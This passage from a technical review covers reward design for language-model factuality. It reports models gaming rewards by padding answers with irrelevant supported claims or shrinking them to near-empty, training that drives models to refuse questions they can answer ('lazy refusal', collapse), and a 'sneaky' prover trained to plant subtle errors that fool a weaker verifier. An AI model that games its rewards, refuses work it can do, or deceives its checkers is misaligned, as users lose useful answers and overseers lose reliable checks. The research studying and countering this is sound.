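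Since the copies differed only in their reward, this is good evidence that the reward caused the change. It is less clear how much of the change was padding, because the win rate measures overall preference, not just relevance. The evaluation also relied on VeriScore and a model judge, and no human checked the results.

With μ at 0.1, the relevance term can deter only blatant padding. Adding ten irrelevant but supported claims to an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 raises S/(1 + T) from 0.73 to 0.78. This increases the total reward unless it lowers the chance of winning the comparison by more than 53 percentage points. Changing the subject from Leon Wildes to immigration law might lower it that much, but a few general remarks probably would not. Setting λ to 0.1 raises the threshold to 81 points, which fits the lower win rate in the last row.

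### An all-or-nothing reward

A stricter reward led to shorter answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer 1 point if every claim had support and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for formatting errors and thin content.

The scoring strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims earns the point 59% of the time, and one with twenty claims earns it 12% of the time. The longer answer therefore earns 0.47 fewer points on average, which outweighs the penalty of at most 0.2 that it avoids.

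The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions about a supplied document, general questions from the LongFact set, and requests for biographies. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that are supported.

| Questions | Training | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | Before | 8.5 | 83.6% | 7.1 |
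| | After | 4.2 | 93.1% | 3.9 |
| LongFact | Before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| | After | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |
| Biographies | Before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| | After | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |

On the supplied documents, the model lost almost half of its supported claims to remove about one unsupported claim per answer, a poor trade-off for a reader who wanted a full account. On biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong, the trained model made fewer claims but more of them had support, even though it had learned to refuse some requests. These figures come from a version whose reward also covered a summary of the model's reasoning, and the improvement on biographies depended on that set-up. When the reward covered only the final answer, supported claims on biographies fell to about 2.7.

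Wang and colleagues describe the brief, uninformative answers as reward hacking and tried two other incentives for detail. One gave the model a point when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short, accurate ones anyway. The other incentive was the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1, so guesses counted as much as facts the model knew. It produced longer answers, but with the lowest accuracy of the options they compared on all three sets of questions.

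### Five methods on one benchmark

These studies each used different questions and measures, so it is hard to tell how well such training works in general. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They first followed each paper's set-up as closely as they could, then used all five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results on the same questions.

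None of the five reproduced in full. FLAME again improved factuality, but the reproduction did not support the original paper's claim that it did so without reducing helpfulness. Judges in the reproduction preferred FLAME's answers to those of a conventionally trained model 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The released FactAlign model beat its base model, but a retrained version did worse than the model it started from, perhaps because the retraining left out a set of general-purpose examples.

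On the common benchmark, no method was significantly better than the original model overall. One of the two significant gains was small: FactGRPO scored 0.017 higher on a combined measure of precision and recall for biographies, counting only relevant claims. The other gain, in FAITH's precision on relevant claims, was misleading because it came from FAITH making almost no claims. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25.

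Amatya and colleagues also used a language model to remove claims irrelevant to the question. The table gives precision before and after this filter for biographies and for Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests.

| Model | Biographies, all claims | Biographies, relevant claims | Alpaca-Fact, all claims | Alpaca-Fact, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
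| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

The filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, except for FAITH. These drops are upper bounds because the filter also removed relevant claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the claims that the filter had called irrelevant.

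FactGRPO's reward favours padding. The first training run left out the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Including the relevance term would have made little difference, because it can add at most 0.1. A second run with the full reward gave much the same results, and in both runs the reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims.

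Much of the padding was evidently there before training, so training did not necessarily make it more common. At least one supported but irrelevant claim appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the models that wrote long answers. The highest was 46%. The filter also lowered the original model's score on biographies by 6.8 points, more than it lowered any trained model's. FactGRPO lost more than the original model only on Alpaca-Fact, where it lost 15.3 points compared with 12.7.

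The FactGRPO run was also too short to be conclusive. It lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published run, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The average reward rose by only 0.014 between the first and last 80 steps, which is too little to show how the reward would change the model over longer training. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas Chen and colleagues had raised it from 25.9% to 47.1%. Their comparison of rewards is therefore still the better evidence on padding, and the reproduction leaves open whether others can obtain the same gains.

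FAITH's answers shrank to about one word because of supervised training on short quiz answers, not reinforcement learning. Biographies averaged 274 words from the original model, 3 after supervised training, and still 3 after reinforcement learning. FAITH's precision also depends heavily on how answers with no claims are scored. VeriScore gives them a precision of zero, which explains FAITH's 10.1% on Alpaca-Fact. Leaving them out would raise that figure to 78.1%, even though the average answer contained only a tenth of a claim.

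Amatya and colleagues tested each of the five methods with only one training run on the common benchmark, using a single model with 8 billion parameters and less computing than the original papers used. A larger model or a longer run might show gains that these runs did not. Still, their results are evidence against the idea that any reward for supported claims reliably makes a model more factual.

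### Removing claims on purpose

Conformal factuality deliberately weakens answers to reach a chosen level of reliability, such as 90% of answers with no false claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed the method and illustrated it with the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. A system that is unsure of the farm can give a less specific answer, such as the state, and in the extreme case it makes no claim.

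In practice, their system only deletes claims. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The best scoring method they tested generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many repeated the claim. The system drops every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer.

The guarantee comes from how the system sets the threshold. People first label the claims in n calibration answers as right or wrong. For each answer, the system records r, the confidence score of its most confident wrong claim, since a threshold just above r would leave only right claims. It then sorts the n values of r from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at number k in the list, where

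k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the error rate the user will accept. The proof assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that they could have come in any order with equal probability. The new answer's own r is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls at or below the threshold is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

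The threshold quickly becomes stricter as the target rises. With 30 calibration answers, an 80% target uses the 25th-lowest value, while a 95% target uses the 30th, which is the highest. At 95%, the most confident mistake in all 30 answers therefore sets the cutoff for claims in every other answer. The filter removes true claims along with errors because real confidence scores don't rank every wrong claim below every right one.

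On biographies, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Most answers lost only some of their detail. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for instance, kept his career but lost his date of birth and award nominations. On competition mathematics, where the claims are steps in a solution, the share rose by about 15 percentage points when they removed only about a tenth of the steps.

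In later tests with stricter targets, the method removed more of the models' answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied it to two models that search for evidence before answering, GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. At a 95% target, only 17% to 60% of questions kept any answer, depending on the model and question set, and 11% to 43% of claims were kept. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports even lower figures for questions that require several searches: 10% to 51% of answers were non-empty, and 4% to 31% of claims were kept.

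An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. After filtering to the 95% target, 17.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, still had at least one claim, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. The official success rate is therefore about 98%, but empty answers account for 83 of those 98 percentage points. Only about 15% of the questions received a non-empty, fully supported answer, compared with 65% before filtering. Users can be more confident in the few answers that remain.

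The guarantee can also fail. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated the filter on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to claims by smaller models. The share of fully correct answers then sometimes fell below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including such false claims in the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

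This sensitivity matters to anyone who wants to train on the filter's output. Conformal filtering alone does not change the model, so content is lost only through selection, which the user has chosen. A model trained on the filtered answers would make different claims with different confidence scores. The old calibration answers would no longer represent its output, so the guarantee would no longer hold until people had labelled new ones.

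### When a weaker claim is the better answer

Leaving out a claim is sensible when it is likely to be wrong and an error would do harm. Suppose a correct claim is worth v to the reader and a false one costs c. Including it is worthwhile on average when its probability of being right exceeds

c/(v + c)

If an error does four times as much harm as a correct claim does good, a claim is worth including only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. That bar might be far higher for a drug dose and much lower for a middle name. The reward S/(1 + T) applies the same bar to both, and that bar depends on the rest of the answer. Conformal factuality lets the user choose the error rate, but it still applies a single threshold to both.

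The weaker claim also has to answer the question. "In Kentucky" is enough for someone who wants to know which state Lincoln was born in, but not for someone planning to visit the farm. Counting the claims that survive, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes, cannot distinguish these cases and would reward padding. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* proposes measuring sufficient correctness, meaning whether an answer contains enough correct information to settle the question. An empty answer would fail this test, and so would one made of irrelevant truths.

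A reader also needs to know that something is missing. Nothing in the filtered biography of Valpy shows that the original gave a date of birth or that the system had low confidence in it. Wang and colleagues suggest training models to state claims firmly or tentatively depending on their confidence. A tentative date of birth gives the reader something to check, but a verifier that labels each claim only as supported or unsupported would penalize it as heavily as a confident error.

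## Rewards that let a model decline hard questions

A model can decline a whole question instead of dropping the doubtful parts of its answer. Selective prediction is the study of systems that may abstain. Researchers judge these systems by their coverage, the share of questions they answer, and by their accuracy on those questions.

Judging a model that can abstain requires both its accuracy on the questions it answers and the share of questions it answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives almost no wrong answers, but it correctly answers only about 5% of all questions, compared with 72% for the second. The first may not be better at judging when to abstain,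 because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability q of being right earns q − λ(1 − q) on average by answering. This is positive exactly when

q > λ/(1 + λ)

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 4.5 raises the threshold to 82%. The same threshold applies to including a claim in a biography if a true claim has a benefit of 1 and a false claim has a harm of λ.

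A developer can set the same threshold by giving credit for abstention instead of penalizing errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that a penalty of 3 for each error gives the same incentive as 75% credit for abstaining (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most of the verifiers in earlier sections give 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer. The penalty λ is then zero, so Chow's threshold is also zero, and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it earns some reward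 on average, whereas abstaining earns none.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
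| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini does slightly better. A penalty of only 0.05 for each error would reverse the order.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. In the 2026 paper, they tested how this scoring affects a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The method reduced errors for all four frontier models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

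These results concern incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train two copies of a model under different grading rules, so they did not measure how much guessing the grading causes. Still, DeepSeek-R1 attempted more questions than DeepSeek-V3, which fits the prediction.

Kalai and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when it is high. Other researchers have used the penalty in the training reward, which is riskier.

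### How an error penalty can lead to total refusal

Chow's rule describes the best policy for a given penalty. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that training can instead drive a model towards refusing every question, including those it would usually get right.

In one of their simulations, the model gets 90% of the easier questions and 20% of the harder ones right, and there are equal numbers of each. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, answering an easier question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a harder one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easier half, which earns an average of 0.225 per question, while answering everything loses 1.475.

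Let σ be the probability that the model answers, and let a number v control it through σ = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), as in the opening section. Che and colleagues call the common penalty for moving away from the original model the KL anchor, because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the weight of the anchor, the total pull on v is

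σ(1 − σ) · [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

Inside the brackets, (1 + λ)q − λ is the average score for answering, and the β term pulls the model back towards its starting point. The factor σ(1 − σ) multiplies both, and it is about 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time and 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. So when the model refuses almost every question, the reward does very little to make it start answering again, and the β term does very little to pull it back.

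This would do little harm if each question had its own v. The model would then move towards answering the easier questions and declining the harder ones, as Chow's rule recommends. In the analysis, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses score on average.
- The questions share a bounded readout, meaning that the model decides whether to answer using one internal signal with a limited range. A change that makes it less likely to answer one question also makes it less likely to answer others.
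- Abstaining is an action the model can choose during training.

In the simulation, the loss on the harder questions outweighs the gain on the easier ones, so training lowers the model's general tendency to answer. If the model answers both kinds equally often, its average reward changes as follows.

| Share of questions answered | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 88% | −1.30 |
| 10% | −0.15 |
| 1% | −0.01 |
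| None | 0 |

The reward rises throughout, even though the model is becoming useless. Near the end, it rises more and more slowly. If D is the average loss per answer, v falls at a rate of about Dσ, so σ falls at a rate of about Dσ². The solution is σ ≈ 1/(Dt), where t is training time, so after ten times as much training the model answers about a tenth as often. Che and colleagues prove a similar law for their full model, with logarithmic corrections.

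The penalty for diverging from the starting model is also too small to rule out total refusal. If the starting model answers 88% of questions and refuses the rest, the penalty for refusing everything is β · ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. Even with β at 0.05, near the top of the usual range, that is only about 0.11, while refusing everything raises the reward by 1.30. Reversing the two distributions in the divergence would make the penalty for total refusal infinite and keep the model answering at least occasionally, but standard training does not do this.

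The opening section's formula treated each question separately and predicted avoidance only where the reward favoured it. Here the reward favours answering the easier questions, but the model stops answering them because it loses reward on harder ones. Refusing every question earns more reward than the starting policy but less than the best one. The model may eventually learn to tell the two kinds of question apart and answer the easier ones again, but this can take extremely long because it has so few answers to learn from.

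### What GRPO does to the penalty

GRPO can also change the threshold, because it rescales the rewards within each group of samples. Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and the eighth answers. A right answer then receives an advantage of 2.65 and a wrong one receives −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100, so any penalty the developer sets has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

The break-even confidence is therefore 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, GRPO encourages the model to answer questions on which it has a 50% to 82% chance of being right, although the penalty was meant to discourage this. This happens when the model answers less than about once per group. When it answers more often, the intended 82% threshold applies. For questions between the two thresholds, these effects balance when the model answers roughly once per group, so the group size determines how often it answers.

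Some developers discard groups in which every reward is the same and draw new samples. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse. Each update becomes more effective but needs more samples, and the two effects cancel.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

To test the theory on a language model, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with three random seeds on a mixture of trivia questions that it usually got right and ones that it usually got wrong. They chose the mixture so that answering every question would lose points. The model had to begin each response with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could calculate its exact probability of answering. The training algorithm did not rescale rewards as GRPO does, so GRPO's distortion could not explain the result.

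On 500 unseen questions from the easier group, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. But the model could still solve most of these questions. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout.

Che and colleagues identified the cause by repeating each run without the reward signal from the harder questions. The median probability of answering the easier questions then stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence of training drift, since the two runs differed only in the reward and no filter was involved.

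The larger Qwen2.5-7B was more cautious from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could solve when it could refuse. Training still cut its probability of answering to about 0.0001, where it stayed for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median probability recovered to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions. Che and colleagues ran this experiment with only one seed, so the timing of the recovery is uncertain.

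Both models come from one family, and the experiments used short questions and a fixed place for the decision to refuse. They did not test refusals in ordinary prose. The full theorem also assumes that separate parameters control the content of answers and refusals. Ordinary Transformers, the design behind most language models, use shared parameters for both, so the proof does not cover them, although the models that collapsed were of this type.

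Other teams have trained models to abstain without such a collapse. TruthRL, a 2025 method, uses GRPO with scores of 1, 0 and −1 and reports fewer false answers. Che and colleagues see no contradiction. They note that TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so GRPO's rescaling does not move the threshold, and they suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough that a model could earn a positive score by answering all of them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check it on TruthRL's data.

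### Abstention rewards that vary with difficulty

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, saw a similar collapse in search agents, which look for evidence over several steps before answering. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and a fixed reward for declining. Setting that reward at just 0.05 led the model to decline 99.9% of questions.

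By Chow's rule, a reward of 0.05 for declining should make the model decline only when its chance of success is below 5%. The model could have done far better, because it learned to answer 49% of questions correctly when trained without that reward. At the start of training, before it had learned to search, its success rate may have been below 5%, in which case declining earned a higher average reward than trying to answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues call this behaviour "lazy refusal" because declining takes much less work than searching.

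Their method, AWA-RL, first measures how often an earlier version of the model answers each question correctly. If that share is p, the reward for declining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. The method adjusts this reward when the model declines more or less often than expected. With γ at 0.2 and no adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is above about 25%. The table compares this setting with fixed rewards, both with and without first training the model to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger model.

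| Starting point | Reward for declining | Declined | Right, of all questions | Right, of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 1.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| | Varies with difficulty | 24.6% | 45.9% | 59.1% |
| After imitation | None | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| | 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| | 0.8 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |
| | Varies with difficulty | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

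After imitation, the varying reward led to fewer refusals and more accurate answers than the fixed reward of 0.2. With a reward of 0.8, the model did not follow Chow's rule closely. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 80%, more than 80% of its answers would have been right, but only 74.7% were.

AWA-RL can discourage a model from learning to solve hard questions. It treats p, the earlier model's success rate on a question, as at least 5%, so declining a question that the earlier model never solved earns about 0.45 before adjustment. If the model later learns to solve that question 40% of the time, declining still earns a higher reward on average. The method also requires testing every training question beforehand, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried it only on questions that require several searches.

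*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty during training from p, the share of attempted answers in each group that are right. It keeps TruthRL's scores of 1, 0 and −1 but adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of samples that abstain. If one attempt in four is right, the advantage of abstaining rises by 0.5, and if three in four are right, it falls by 0.5.

Under TIAR, the threshold for attempting a question is the same whatever its difficulty. Attempting earns 2p − 1 on average and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, so attempting earns more exactly when p is above one half, as under the fixed scores. TIAR strengthens the incentive to make whichever choice the fixed scores already favour. It has no effect when every sample in a group abstains, because there are no attempts from which to calculate p, so it could not get a model that had stopped answering to start again.

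The measured benefit is small. TIAR outscored the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, using a measure that combines how often a model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are correct. Tossing a coin 31 times would give at least 17 heads about 36% of the time. Pan and colleagues also trained each model only once.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence between 0 and 1. After training, the developer uses Chow's rule to set a threshold and withholds answers with reported confidence below it. A hospital and a quiz website could use the same model with different thresholds.

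The reward for the report is the Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the average score is

1 − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c²

Its slope in c is 2(q − c), so the model does best by reporting c = q. This slope has no factor that vanishes as c approaches 0, unlike the gradient on the decision to answer.

If only the confidence report were rewarded, a model could gain on hard questions by giving a bad answer and reporting no confidence in it. The average score for an honest report is 1 − q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the answer is right. This is 0.79 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and 1 for an answer that is certainly wrong. Che and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward of α for a right answer. The slope of the total reward in q is then α − 1 + 2q, which is positive for every q if α is greater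 than 1. They used α = 2.

This reward raised the 1.5B model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model, again with one seed, ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. However, the confidence came from a small classifier that read the model's internal state, so the experiments do not show that a model would state its confidence as accurately in words.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, had their model report its confidence more coarsely, in words. After each answer, the model adds "sure" or "unsure", and they count "unsure" as abstaining. It earns the confidence reward for "sure" when at least five of ten sampled answers have the same meaning, and for "unsure" otherwise. A model could earn this reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and adding "sure", so An and Xu also added a reward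 for correct answers.

The researchers trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on one set of questions and tested it on others. On science exam questions, the original model answered 65.3% correctly. After training with their method, it answered 52.4% correctly and with confidence. With R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, the figure was only 14.6%. Their method therefore gave up some correct answers, but far fewer than R-Tuning did.

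### Better answers or better abstention?

When a model trained to abstain makes fewer errors, it may have learned when to abstain, or it may give better answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two by comparing methods at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it withholds 30 answers, 24 of which would have been wrong. Among the 70 it still gives, training fixes 5 more errors than it introduces, leaving 11 errors, or 16%. If its answers hadn't improved, it would have made 16 errors, or 23%.

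TruthRL was compared with the untrained model plus an external filter, using three models and three sets of factual questions. The filter sampled several answers to each question and withheld the model's answer if their meanings varied too much. Of the answers the filter withheld, 84.6% would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL still made fewer errors when both answered the same share of questions, because training had improved the answers themselves.

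Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained the same models only to answer correctly and added a filter afterwards. Their reward gives −1 for anything but a right answer, so it encourages guessing as much as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize do, but the filter can withhold the guesses. The best overall of the several filters they tried, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, gave an average error rate of 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.3% for the untrained models with the earlier filter.

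The advantage over TruthRL comes from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. On the other two, the error rate was slightly higher than TruthRL's on average. The study better supports the claim that separate training and filtering can match abstention training than the claim that they beat it. Filtering also has a practical advantage, since a developer can change the threshold at any time.

TruthRL's coverage, by contrast, was hard to control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained the models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which should move Chow's threshold from 25% to 50% to 75%. Yet coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, it was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%. The models had not collapsed, since coverage ranged from 19% to 92% across the nine combinations. TruthRL's training also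 improved the answers in all nine, which counts against the idea that permission to abstain always stops a model from improving its answers.

### When declining is avoidance

A model is right to decline when its chance of answering correctly is below the threshold that the stakes require, or when the question has no answer. The threshold also depends on what happens after the model declines. In *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the reward for abstaining represents the value of a fallback, such as passing the problem to a person or a stronger model. If the fallback is good, declining early saves time. Aletheia was probably also right to give no answer after its verifier had rejected every attempt at an Erdős problem, since mathematicians would otherwise have had more wrong proofs to check.

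Even when a model chooses well which questions to decline, it gives up some correct answers. Davidov and colleagues stop a model partway through its reasoning when its estimated chance of success falls below the value of the fallback. On a set of olympiad problems, a Qwen2.5 model was right 43% of the time without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 91% of those it answered, compared with 75% for the best rival method, but it solved only about 9% of the full set. That could be a good trade if an expert takes the declined problems, but it would be a poor one for a student who wants help.

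Declining a question is avoidance if the model's chance of answering correctly was above the threshold for attempting it. The direct test is to make the model answer the questions it declined and compare its success rate with that threshold. The collapsed 1.5B model clearly fails this test. Coverage and accuracy on answered questions could not have revealed the problem, because a model that declines 90% of questions may be avoiding work or may have been given very hard questions.

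The test can miss avoidance that starts before a model has learned a skill. The search agent that refused 99.9% of questions might have failed most of them if forced to answer, which would make its refusals look justified. Yet the same model learned to answer about half of them when trained with no reward for declining. For such tasks, it is better to compare the model with a copy trained without the option to decline.

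## Solutions trained to convince a weaker checker

In the earlier sections, a reward or a filter had the unwanted effect of leading models to produce answers that were easy to certify. Some researchers instead aim for answers that are easy to check, because people and small models will have to judge the work of much more capable models. They call a solution legible if a reader can reliably tell whether it is right.

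Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with grade-school word problems. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on final answers alone. It became much more accurate, but it also began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), these judges made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions. Their performance declined most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

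### A game between provers and a verifier

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) scores them. The prover learns to write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role.

The training aims for two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues settled for approximate versions of both, since neither people nor language models are perfect judges.

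They trained their verifier with about a thousandth of the compute used to train the prover. In each round, they trained the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, labeled using an answer key. They then trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that assigned its role. They added the wrong solutions that fooled the verifier to its training data for the next round, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

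The sneaky prover's errors became more subtle over the rounds. In one problem, two people have to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. A solution from a late round is sound except that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of gallons they need to buy from three to four, and each person's share of the cost from $75 to $100.

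Seventy-five people gave almost 16,000 verdicts on solutions from different stages of training. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often. Both models restarted from the same weights in every round, and only the verifier's training data changed, so this is good evidence that a better verifier produced a more legible prover. The test excluded about a third of the problems in each round because a model's sampled solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect.

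Training against a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate but illegible solutions, and training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of the usual size. When asked for the age of someone's father, a prover trained against this small verifier wrote many lines about introducing "useful notations" and concluded that he paid $385, when the correct answer was 45 years.

Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the answer was right. The prover's accuracy on the training problems eventually fell below 20%, except against some of the better-trained verifiers, which held up for 8,000 training steps. A small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the resulting solutions. Training for the verifier's score alone can therefore make a model worse at the task, though how much worse depends on how hard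 the verifier is to fool.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Together, these figures would put the starting accuracy at about 40%.

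The prover's accuracy may have dropped because it failed more of the hard problems, or because it chose simpler methods that were easier to follow but more often wrong. It could not have switched to an easier question, because the answer key fixed the task. Kirchner and colleagues do not break down the drop in accuracy by difficulty or method, so their results cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Someone could do so by comparing the methods that the two models used on the problems that only the correctness-trained model solved.

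The reward gives the prover a reason to prefer convincing methods, because it depends on how each solution's verifier score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The table shows the helpful prover's reward for a solution that scores 0.5 above the average and for one that scores below it.

| Solution | Scores 0.5 above average | Scores below average |
|---|---|---|
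| Right | 0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1 |

Suppose one method is right 90% of the time but scores below average, and another is right half the time but scores 0.5 above average. On average, the first earns −1 and the second earns 0, so training favours the less accurate method. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because it gave more stable progress. A version that put correctness first worked less well, perhaps because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding errors.

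Other features of the experiment may also have contributed to the tax. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with two prompts, so learning to write wrong solutions may have made the model worse at writing correct ones. The helpful prover's accuracy did fall towards the end of each round. It was also still improving from round to round, so more rounds might have reduced the tax.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that accuracy was lower because the prover's working had to be legible. A model that has to explain each step as it solves a problem can't use rough notes, false starts or private shorthand. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

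### A solver and a translator

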